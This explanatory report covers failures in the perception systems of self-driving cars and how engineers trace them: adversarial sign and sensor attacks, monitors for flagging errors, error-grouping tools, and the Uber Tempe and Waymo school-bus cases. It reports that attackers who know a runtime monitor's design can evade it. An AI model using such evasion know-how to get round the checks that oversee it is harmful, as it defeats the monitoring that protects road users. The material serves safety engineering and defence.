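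Newer research supports their prediction that false signs are easier to produce. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes images that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a model classifies as traffic signs. The researchers report a 97% success rate against the commercial systems of two leading car brands. Two of them also worked on the earlier study, so this is not an independent check.

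Even a successful attack on the detector may not change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks hid objects from the detector more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also included tracking, planning and control. A laboratory success rate is therefore evidence of a weakness in the model, but engineers have to test the whole car to learn whether that weakness is dangerous.

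### Attack or accident?

After a crash, investigators may find that a detector missed something but not know whether someone caused the miss deliberately. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied a weakness that can cause accidents and that attackers can also exploit. They started from 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged had hit parked emergency vehicles. They used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a car with emergency lights for 30 seconds, with the lights flashing only in the second half, and ran four publicly available detectors on the video. The detectors' scores for the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off but dropped repeatedly once they were flashing, falling below 0.4 in three of the four detectors.

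The problem occurred mainly in the dark. A parked police car could cause it by accident, as could an attacker who deliberately switched on similar lights. The experiment doesn't establish what caused the Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector, and investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause.

In this case, the video alone could not distinguish an attack from an accident. Each kind of attack resembles some ordinary mishap, and investigators need different records to tell them apart:

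| Possible attack | Similar accident | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Altered object | Dirt, damage or graffiti on a sign | The sign itself, and pictures of it from other cars and earlier days |
| Altered image | A fault in the cable or the image compression | The camera's original image and the image that reached the model |
| Interference with a sensor | Low sun, emergency lights or a faulty camera | Video from before and after the error, exposure settings and readings from other sensors |
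| Tampered training data | Careless labelling | Dated copies of the data and a log of who changed them |

For all four, investigators also need the preserved model and its outputs. They should keep the original image rather than a compressed copy, since compression can erase an attacker's small changes.

Investigators can then replace the suspicious object with a harmless one. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack that used a pattern printed on an umbrella against drones that follow a target. The pattern worked on three commercial drones. To check whether any umbrella would have confused the drones by blocking their view, the researchers repeated the test ten times with a plain black umbrella, and none of the drones reacted. A different pattern with similar brightness also failed, so the successful pattern was probably the cause.

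This kind of test can show why the detector failed, but not whether someone intended it to fail. If a plain sticker hides a stop sign from the detector as well as an elaborate pattern does, the detector has a general problem with partly covered signs. An attacker or a vandal could have put the sticker there. Witnesses, security footage or similar stickers at other junctions would be better evidence of intent.

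Whether the error was an accident or an attack affects who has to act. If it was an accident, the manufacturer's safety engineers have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company may have to recall the cars. If it was an attack, the company's cybersecurity duties may apply too, and the police have an attacker to look for. In either case, the road authority has to clean the sign, and the manufacturer still has a detector that fails when a sticker covers part of a sign.

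When Feldman and colleagues reported their results, Tesla replied that hostile changes to a car's surroundings fall outside its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting security flaws. NHTSA said it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights. A company could send every such report to both its safety and its security engineers, without waiting to learn whether anyone acted deliberately.

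### Can software recognise its own errors?

Investigators would find their job easier if the system flagged doubtful outputs as they happened. In 2019, Bahat and colleagues measured how well their mirror-image test does this. They scored it by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1.

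The test scored close to 1 against attackers who didn't know about it. On ordinary ImageNet errors it scored only 0.852, hardly better than the 0.842 from the model's own confidence alone. A more elaborate checking model reached 0.875.

Attackers who knew about the mirror-image test evaded its basic form every time, with changes that people would hardly notice. After Bahat and colleagues adjusted the test, attackers who wanted a particular wrong answer succeeded 53% of the time and had to change the image about ten times as much as attackers who ignored the test. Those changes were visible, but this protects a system only if somebody is looking at its images, which is rarely true in a moving car. Attackers who would accept any wrong answer could still evade the adjusted test without obvious changes.

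*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) compares three runtime monitors, one watching the model's inputs, one its internal values and one its outputs. It tests them on 79 sets of images that include unfamiliar categories, noise, severe sensor faults, changed conditions such as snow, and attacks. It scores each monitor from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 for chance.

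The study concluded that the three monitors were no more accurate than chance overall, and found no statistically significant difference between them. On attacked images, the scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.19. Some results were much better, but they didn't carry over to similar conditions. For example, the monitor that checked the inputs scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow and −0.28 on the same signs in thick fog.

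The monitors also made performance worse on normal images. On German traffic signs, the classifier alone scored 0.96 on the same scale. Adding a monitor that could cancel its answers lowered the score to between 0.50 and 0.64, because the monitor rejected many correct classifications. A car with such a monitor might repeatedly prompt its driver to take over unnecessarily.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Ferreira and colleagues used a small classifier with about 100,000 parameters, so we can infer little about current models from their scores. But attackers who know how a defence works are still a problem. In their 2025 review, Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that detecting an attacked image is as hard as building a model that resists the attack. They recommend testing every defence against informed attackers, because such attackers have defeated many published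 defences.

A blurred photograph and a deliberate alteration can set off the same warning, so even a reliable monitor would not be enough to diagnose the cause. A company could still use the warnings to decide which images to keep for an investigation.

### Who should know the causes?

A list of the conditions in which a detector fails helps engineers repair it and helps buyers avoid using it in those conditions. It can also help an attacker who can create one of them. This applies even to a list compiled purely for safety, as the emergency lights show.

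Researchers usually tell the manufacturer before they publish. Wang and colleagues reported their results to the makers of the four cars they tested and agreed not to reveal which cars these were. Their paper names five models that include those four. Withholding the names of the tested cars gives the manufacturer of the vulnerable car some protection while it works on a repair, but owners of the five models can't tell whether their own car is the one that misses stop signs.

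Secrecy also makes research harder to check. None of the teams behind the three attacks had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and conversations with the researchers. In a laboratory test, their version of one attack succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% in the original paper. Without the code, they could not tell exactly where the difference came from.

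The case for secrecy is strongest for a working attack pattern that someone could print and use before the manufacturer has updated its cars. It is much weaker for conditions that occur without an attacker. Keeping a detector's problems at dusk secret would do little to stop attackers, who can't control the daylight, but it would leave drivers unaware of a danger they face every evening. A manufacturer could publish the conditions and error rates while giving the exact patterns only to regulators and to other companies whose models might have the same weakness.

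Gun detection is a harder case because a school needs to know which weapons and camera positions cause misses, but a public list would show an attacker how to avoid detection. The vendor could give the details to the school in confidence and publish only the overall rate of misses, measured by an independent tester. Parents could then use that rate to judge whether the system works, without its specific weaknesses being revealed to attackers.

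## How do engineers trace an error to its cause?

Engineers have to discover the conditions in which a detector fails before its manufacturer can warn anyone about them. They often start with a single failure, such as a car that did not brake for a pedestrian at dusk. They preserve the evidence, reproduce the error and find the stage of the system where it began. Then they look for similar errors, propose a cause that would explain them, and test it by changing only the suspected cause.

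### Keeping enough evidence to repeat the error

Engineers can rerun the detector if they have the original image and the exact version of the model. To learn how the car used the result, they also need the timed output of every later stage. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) argues that a platform for testing robots can't guide improvements if it records only success or failure. It recommends using logs of actions, collisions and changes in objects' positions, along with key images.

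A car's log should also include the boxes that scored below the threshold. A pedestrian whose box scored 0.45 was almost detected, and slightly better light might have been enough. If the model put no box near her, the weakness is larger and may have a different cause.

Simulators make this step much easier. *RoboQuest* (2026), which tests AI models that control robots, saves the simulator's state 20 times a second, along with the three camera views the model receives at each decision. The researchers can then replay the exact scene and work out which objects were visible in each view. Engineers can't replay a real street this way, so after a crash they have to reconstruct the scene from other sensors, maps and witnesses.

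They then run the saved image through the saved model. If the model misses the pedestrian again, they can look for the cause in the image and the model. If it finds her this time, something else was different in the car. The car's software may have resized the image differently, or its processor may have been too busy to handle the frame in time. Engineers who skip this step could spend weeks studying the model when the fault is elsewhere.

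### Finding the stage where the failure began

Even if the model misses her again, a later stage may also have gone wrong. To check, the engineers can replace the detector's output with a correct box around the pedestrian in every frame, then run the tracking and planning software on the corrected recording. If the simulated car now brakes, the detector's error was necessary for the failure. If it still drives on, a later stage is also at fault. Correct boxes alone would probably not have prevented the robotaxi from hitting the articulated bus, because its tracker had discarded a correct detection.

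Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, automate this kind of test for software agents that follow written directions through a building. They divide the agent's work into perception, memory, planning and decision, and produce an expected output for each. An image-labelling model identifies the objects in view, and a route finder with access to the whole map supplies a good route. They judge each decision against the agent's own plan, so an agent that follows a bad plan has made a planning error, not a decision error. Using the expected outputs to repair failed runs eliminated between 81% and 97% of the failures. The remaining failures may have had several causes, or the expected outputs may have been wrong, since some of them came from another model.

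When one stage of a system produces a wrong output, later stages often do too, because each depends on the one before. Engineers usually attribute the failure to the earliest corrupted stage. *NovaPlan* (2026), which describes a robot that plans its movements from generated videos, assigns a failed action to the first stage whose output the next stage can't reliably use. If the robot misjudges depth and its tracking then goes wrong too, the failure is attributed to depth estimation. This rule is practical because improving the tracker would achieve little while the depth estimates remained wrong.

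*GG-Nav* (2026) turns the rule into a checklist for robots that search for an object. A program asks these questions in order, and the first "no" determines the stage:

1. Did the object ever come into the camera's view?
2. Did the model identify it?
3. Did the model keep track of it?
4. Did the robot get within a metre of it?
5. Did the robot stop close enough to count as a success, within 25 centimetres?

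The simulator knows where every object is, so the program can answer all five without a human reviewer.

The earliest error doesn't always cause the failure. An agent might mislabel a chair, still find its way, and then fail because of a later planning error. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) therefore disregards errors from which a robot recovers and picks the earliest unresolved error that prevented it from completing the task. This requires some judgement. In a check of 30 failures, three reviewers working independently all agreed on six of the seven classified as task-planning failures.

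Errors are also hard to trace because a system's actions change what its camera records next. A car that brakes late is closer to the pedestrian in the next frame, which may make her easier or harder to detect. For this reason, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* against assuming that failures are strictly linear. They also point out that a safety mechanism can prevent harm while leaving an earlier fault undiagnosed. If an emergency brake keeps preventing crashes when the detector misses something, engineers have no crash to investigate, so they should also examine the occasions when the brake activated.

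The rule also requires engineers to name one stage when repairing either of two would work, for example by improving the detector or lowering the threshold. When they correctly identify the detector as the earliest faulty stage in the car, they still haven't found the root cause, because the developers chose the detector's training data long before the car reached the road.

### Was the information missing or unused?

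A faulty detector may have lost the information it needed, or it may have had the information and still given the wrong answer. *RoboQuest* makes a similar distinction for whole robots. When a robot doesn't notice an error, the paper classifies the failure as a wrong decision if the robot's cameras had shown the decisive evidence, and as missing evidence if they hadn't.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) looked for the same difference inside models that answer questions about traffic scenes. These models have three main parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into a form a language model can use, and the language model produces the answer. The numbers passing through these parts are called activations.

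The researchers used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one feature, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way an object faced. They ran the images through each model and recorded the activations at every layer. They then trained a "linear probe" for each layer, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict which version of the scene the model received. If two versions are equally common, a probe that is right only half the time is no better than guessing. If probes do well in the vision encoder but poorly after the projector, for example, the projector has probably lost the information.

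The study covered five small models, one of them in two versions, all with fewer than four billion parameters because the computers in cars can't run much larger ones. The probes could reliably tell whether an object was present, from the middle of the vision encoder to the last layer of the language model. They were much worse at telling which way it faced. The layout of the encoder's activations sometimes preserved this information indirectly, especially at short distances, but no layer represented it as directly as it represented presence. This may help explain why other vision-language models so often got the direction of a child seat wrong, although the BMW study did not examine their internals. Probes also did worse when objects were further away.

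Theodoridis and colleagues found two kinds of error. In a "perceptual failure", the relevant information isn't linearly encoded in the model's activations. In a "cognitive failure", the information is linearly encoded, but the model still answers incorrectly. The car would behave the same way after either, but the repairs may differ. Better image features might correct a perceptual failure, while a cognitive failure may require more training in connecting image features with words.

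A linear probe can fail even when the information is still present, because it can only find information that a weighted sum can extract. Theodoridis and colleagues state that "not encoded" in their study means only "not linearly encoded". Even a successful probe doesn't show what the model does with the information. Engineers could get stronger evidence by altering the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

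### Sorting a detector's errors by type

To decide what to work on first, engineers need to look at many errors together. *TIDE: A General Toolbox for Identifying Object Detection Errors* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) describes a widely used program for this. The program compares each box from the detector with the correct boxes in the test data. The overlap between two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, so it runs from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. TIDE normally counts a box as correct if it has the right category and an overlap of at least 0.5, and treats an overlap below 0.1 as background. It then sorts the errors into six types and calculates how the results would change if the detector made no errors of a given type.

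| Type | The detector's error | How TIDE repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Good overlap with an object, wrong category | Corrects the category |
| Localisation | Right category, overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 | Corrects the position of the box |
| Both | Wrong category, overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 | Removes the box |
| Duplicate | A second box on an object that the detector has already found | Removes the box |
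| Background | A box where there is no object | Removes the box |
| Missed | An object that no correct box finds and no classification or localisation error explains | Leaves the object out of the count |

TIDE measures how much each repair raises average precision, a standard metric for detectors. To compute a simplified version of this metric, engineers rank the boxes by the detector's confidence, highest first. At each correct box, they note the share of boxes so far that were correct. They then add up these shares and divide by the number of objects in the images.

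Suppose a test contains four pedestrians and the detector outputs four boxes. In order of score, the first box is correct, the second is on a lamp post, the third is correct, and the fourth is on a pedestrian but overlaps her by only 0.4, too little to count as correct. The detector puts no box on the fourth pedestrian. Counting from the highest score down, the share of correct boxes is 1 at the first box and 2/3 at the third, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 41.7%.

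| Repair | Average precision | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | |
| Remove the box on the lamp post | 50.0% | 8.3 |
| Move the badly placed box | 60.4% | 18.7 |
| Leave out the missed pedestrian | 55.6% | 13.9 |
| All three | 100% | 58.3 |

The separate gains add up to only about 41 points, because some repairs add more once the others have been made. Some earlier tools repaired the error types one after another, so the measured importance of each type depended on the order. TIDE avoids this by starting from the original output for each repair.

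The engineers would raise average precision most by first correcting the position of the boxes, but average precision doesn't measure danger. A slightly misplaced box may be good enough to make a car brake, while a pedestrian the detector misses could die. Engineers can also learn little about causes from the error types, since TIDE classes both a pedestrian hidden by darkness and one unlike anything in the training data as "missed".

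### Grouping errors by what they have in common

A test can produce errors on thousands of images, too many for an engineer to keep in mind. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) present HUDD, a method that sorts these images into groups. The engineer then works out what the images in each group have in common. The team developed HUDD with IEE, a company that makes sensors for monitoring the inside of cars.

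1. HUDD collects the test images that the model got wrong and calculates a heatmap for each, which estimates how much each part of the model contributed to the wrong answer. It starts with the model's final score and works backwards, dividing each neuron's share of the responsibility among the neurons that fed into it. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a third, they receive three-quarters and one-quarter of its share.
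2. It measures how different the heatmaps are from one another. Each image starts in a group of its own, and the program repeatedly merges similar groups. It does this for every layer of the model and keeps the layer that gives the most compact groups.
3. An engineer looks at a few images from each group and names what they share, such as a closed eye or a face turned to the left.
4. The engineers collect new, unlabelled images, and HUDD selects those that most resemble the groups.
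5. People label the selected images. HUDD duplicates some of them so that rare problems get enough weight, and then retrains the model on the old and new images together.

The engineer in step 3 can also decide how much a group matters for safety. For example, a model that checks whether a car seat is occupied may go wrong when a child seat has a bag in it. The engineer could retrain it with more pictures of bags in child seats, or add a radar if that doesn't help.

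HUDD needs access to the inside of the model, which a company that has bought the model may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents a second method, SAFE, which replaces HUDD's heatmaps with the output of a different model. This model, already trained on ImageNet, converts each image into 512 numbers. SAFE condenses these to 256, then groups the images in each dense region, where many images have similar numbers, and sets aside isolated images as noise. It can find groups of any shape, but a very rare problem with only two or three examples may end up in the noise. To retrain the original model, SAFE picks the new images closest to the dense centres of the groups, about 30% as many as there were errors in the test. In the slowest case SAFE took three and a half minutes, compared with 65 minutes for HUDD.

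### Do the groups correspond to real causes?

The researchers tested both methods on six models. Four were for monitoring drivers and judged gaze direction, whether the eyes were open, head position and the position of facial features. The other two recognised traffic signs and eyeglasses. For three of the driver-monitoring models, a simulator had generated the faces, so the researchers knew the exact angle of each head and eye. They listed conditions in which they expected errors, such as a gaze on the border between two categories or a head turned so far that one eye disappears. They then checked how well the groups matched this list.

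| | Gaze direction | Eyes open or closed | Head position |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUDD groups that match a listed condition | 86% | 57% | 88% |
| SAFE groups that match a listed condition | 86% | 100% | 90% |
| Listed conditions that HUDD found | 71% | 50% | 60% |
| Listed conditions that SAFE found | 92% | 64% | 80% |

SAFE's 64% for open and closed eyes is better than it looks, because the conditions it missed concerned gaze direction, which matters little for this task.

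To find out how many images an engineer has to inspect, the team asked 19 doctoral students to say what the images in a group had in common. The students were right 89% of the time with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen. The differences may be due to chance, but five images were evidently enough. But they chose from a list that included the right answer, and an engineer facing a new problem would have no such list.

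*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 versions of these clustering methods on errors whose causes the researchers had introduced themselves, such as poor lighting or a badly configured camera. For the best versions, on average, 94.3% of the images in a group shared a cause, and the groups covered 96.7% of the causes. The results held even for causes responsible for less than 10% of the errors. However, the researchers tested the models on their own, not as part of a car, so the groups don't show which errors would lead to a failure.

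Engineers have good reason to doubt the heatmaps in HUDD. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) erased what image classifiers had learned by replacing their internal numbers with random ones. A heatmap that explains a model's output should then change completely. Some kinds did, but others, such as those made by guided backpropagation, hardly changed and looked much like a drawing of the edges in the picture. An engineer could find such a map convincing even though it contains almost no information about the model.

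The study did not test the kind of heatmap that HUDD uses, but *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) found the same weakness in several methods that pass responsibility backwards, including versions of HUDD's. Sixt and colleagues traced the weakness to rules that count only positive contributions, and Fahmy and colleagues describe a rule of this kind. HUDD's groups may therefore depend more on what the images look like than on why the model got them wrong. SAFE's results also suggest this, since SAFE never examines the faulty model and still does at least as well as HUDD on every measure in the table. Grouping images by appearance is useful, but it doesn't explain how the model reached its answers.

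### How much did retraining help?

The models' accuracy rose by up to 30 percentage points after retraining with HUDD and up to 34 with SAFE. Attaoui and colleagues also retrained each model with a similar number of randomly chosen new images to see how much of the gain came from grouping the errors.

| Model | Original accuracy | Random images | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
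| Eyes open or closed | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 66.30% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Facial features | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

Most of the largest gains came from adding new images of any kind. For facial features, SAFE raised accuracy by 34 points, and random images alone raised it by about 29. This 5-point lead over random images was SAFE's largest among the six models. For open and closed eyes, SAFE led by about 4 points, and its gain was almost twice that of random images. For gaze direction, random images brought no gain, and SAFE's gain was less than 1 point.

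SAFE's advantage over random selection may also be somewhat inflated. The researchers used the errors in the test set to choose the new images and then measured the improvement on the same test set. A fairer comparison would use test images that played no part in the selection.

### Searching for weak slices automatically

HUDD and SAFE group only the images that a model gets wrong, which can mislead an engineer about the cause of the errors. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 pedestrians wear dark coats, and a detector misses 40 of them and 60 of the other 6,000. It misses 1% of each group. An engineer who sees only the 100 misses might still conclude that dark coats cause misses, because 40 of the missed pedestrians wear them. To notice that the rates are equal, the engineer has to look at the correct detections as well.

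Slice discovery methods search all the test images for subsets with an unusually high error rate. One of the best known is Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022). It uses a model that represents both images and text as lists of numbers, so that a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" get similar numbers. Domino groups images with similar content, similar labels and similar outputs from the model under test. It then describes each group with the phrase whose numbers fit best.

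The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 slices they already knew about. It identified 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced exactly the right name in 35% of the tests. An engineer using it would get some useful leads but could not assume the model had no other weak slices.

Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) reversed the order in *HiBug2*. Their program first chooses attributes that might matter for the task, such as lighting or a person's pose, and labels every image with them. It then searches for combinations of attributes with high error rates. Because the attributes have names from the start, engineers don't have to guess what the images in a high-error group have in common. The program can also predict weaknesses on combinations that don't appear in the test images. However, it can't find a weakness that depends on an attribute missing from its list.

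A search through many combinations of attributes also produces false leads. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,160 slices if each slice uses up to three of them. Even if a detector were equally good on every slice, about 58 would look significantly worse by chance at the usual 5% level. Engineers should therefore check any slice they discover on new images.

People can also misread a real slice. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 people 40 slices from two discovery methods and asked them to describe where an object detector performed badly. The slices helped more than a simple baseline, but some of the descriptions were wrong. The images in a slice could appear to share an obvious feature even though the detector did no worse on other images with that feature. An engineer could collect thousands of images to match such a description and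 barely improve the detector.

### Testing a cause by changing it

Even if a detector's higher error rate on a slice recurs on new images, that shows only a correlation. A detector that often misses pedestrians at dusk may do so because of the low light, or because more people wear dark coats in winter, when dusk falls during the evening rush hour. To separate these explanations, engineers have to change one factor and keep the others the same.

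Suppose they build 500 street scenes in a simulator, each with one pedestrian, and render every scene twice, once at noon and once at dusk. The coat, the parked van and the pedestrian's position are identical in both versions. The detector gives these results:

| | Found at noon | Missed at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Found at dusk | 395 | 10 |
| Missed at dusk | 65 | 30 |

It misses 40 pedestrians at noon (8%) and 95 at dusk (19%), a difference of 11 percentage points. The 395 pedestrians it finds both times and the 30 it misses both times don't contribute to the difference. Let *b* be the 65 pedestrians it misses only at dusk, *c* the 10 it misses only at noon, and *n* the 500 scenes. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

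(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

This gives an interval of 11 ± 3.3 points, or 7.7 to 14.3. The whole interval is well above zero, so the change to dusk almost certainly causes more misses in the simulator. If the engineers had used 500 scenes for noon and 500 different ones for dusk, the same error rates would have given a wider margin of about 4.2 points.

The interval accounts only for chance in which scenes the engineers built, not for differences between simulated and real dusk, such as the noise a real camera adds to dark images. The engineers can reduce this uncertainty by rebuilding some of the scenes on a test track, as Sorokin and Friedl did with their car interiors. They should also test combinations of changes, since a miss may depend on several conditions at once.

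*What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) describes an experiment on a real robot arm that had to put a cube in a bowl. The researchers disturbed the arm's camera images or its surroundings in four ways and measured how much each disturbance contributed to failures, from 0 to 1. They also asked a vision-language model to rate how responsible each disturbance was.

| Disturbance | Measured effect | Vision-language model's rating |
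|---|---|---|
| Near-darkness | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Blur | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| An additional object | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The vision-language model ranked the disturbances correctly but greatly overrated the effect of the additional object, which was almost harmless. An engineer who relied on its rating might have spent time training the robot to ignore clutter. This error is also a reason for caution about other studies that use a language model to assign causes, such as the one by Guo and colleagues. The researchers trained a separate model on their experimental results, and its estimates for new runs were within 0.03 of the measured effects. This model can also stop the robot when a failure becomes likely.

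Engineers who don't have a simulator or a robot can edit real photographs. They might darken a noon photograph to imitate dusk, but this leaves out headlights and long shadows. An edit can also affect the model in ways unrelated to the suspected cause. For example, Bennett and Min blacked out rectangles of the background in two pictures of ships, which produced pictures unlike any photograph. Engineers can control for this by making an equally large edit somewhere else, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped random patches of X-rays.

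These experiments identify the condition that triggers the error, but not why the model is weak in that condition. If the engineers suspect that the training data has too few dusk images, they have to change the data to test this. Suppose they add 2,000 dusk images and retrain the detector, and its misses on 500 new dusk scenes fall from 95 to 45. They should also retrain the original detector with 2,000 ordinary images added, because the SAFE results show how much any new images can help. If that reduces the misses to 80, the dusk images account for only 35 of the 50 pedestrians that the detector no longer misses. Training involves some randomness, so the engineers should repeat both versions several times. If the ordinary images help just as much, the shortage of dusk images was probably not the cause, and the engineers should look at other possibilities, such as the camera's exposure settings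 or the image resolution.

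## What did investigations of deployed systems find?

Investigators can't rerun a real crash with one detail changed. They work from logs, video and what the company tells them, so it matters who made the diagnosis. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates crashes and publishes its view of the probable cause. A recall filing gives the manufacturer's account. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opens a probe, it has a concern but has not reached a finding, and a lawsuit consists of allegations until a court rules on them. Official investigators have finished their work on only two of the cases below: the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, and the weapon alarm in Baltimore County.

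### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, outside a crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph without braking, although an Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise the software.

The car had detected the pedestrian but did not slow down, according to an early official account reported in KQED's *Safety Agency*. It had radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light and works at night. The car's video makes darkness seem an obvious explanation, because she comes into view only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see much better than the video suggests. The final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019),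 explains why the car did not slow down.

The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software then put her in one category after another:

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
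| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go by combining its past positions with a goal typical of its category. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. Whenever the category changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but after each change the software had no record of her movement and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When her category stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the next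 lane, as a car or a bicycle would.

Classifying the pedestrian correctly might not have been enough, because Uber had not programmed in any expectation that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to watch for people crossing mid-block. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

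The late prediction greatly increased the braking needed to stop in time. To stop within a distance *d*, a car travelling at speed *v* has to decelerate at *v*²/(2*d*) or more. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the Volvo was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, so a gentle 2.7 m/s² would have been enough. At 1.2 seconds, when the software recognised the danger, the car was about 22 metres away and needed roughly 8.5 m/s². Police estimated that the car could manage about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s².

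Uber had also programmed the software to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real or the operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The software made no sound to alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car was less than 4 metres from the woman. Uber's design allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent a collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gradually.

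If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the danger, it would still have hit the woman, but at about 18 mph instead of 39 mph, according to a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to reach full force. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had switched it off while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

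The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she kept her phone, and she looked up about one second before impact. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

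After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its category changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. It removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when that could only soften an impact. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied in detail. When it resumed road testing, it initially used only a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph.

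The NTSB regarded wrong classifications as normal in an experimental system and criticised Uber for failing to prepare for them, whereas an engineer who attributes a failure to the earliest faulty stage would probably blame the classification. Changing the tracking software to keep past positions was also the broader repair, because it helps whenever an object's classification is uncertain. Training the model on more pictures of people pushing bicycles would help with only one kind of pedestrian.

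### Waymo and school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report.

The car had stopped for the school bus at first, then drove on. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was a software release from August 2025 that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The software is designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the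 way. Waymo's explanation does not involve the cameras missing the bus's lights or stop arm.

The rule about priority vehicles was older than the new prediction method and had not caused this behaviour before, so Waymo attributed the problem to the combination of the two. A better detector would not have helped much, because the car must already have recognised the bus to try to make way for it.

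Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in cars passing school buses. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritise waiting for a school bus over clearing the way. It counted 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its updated cars were better than human drivers in these situations.

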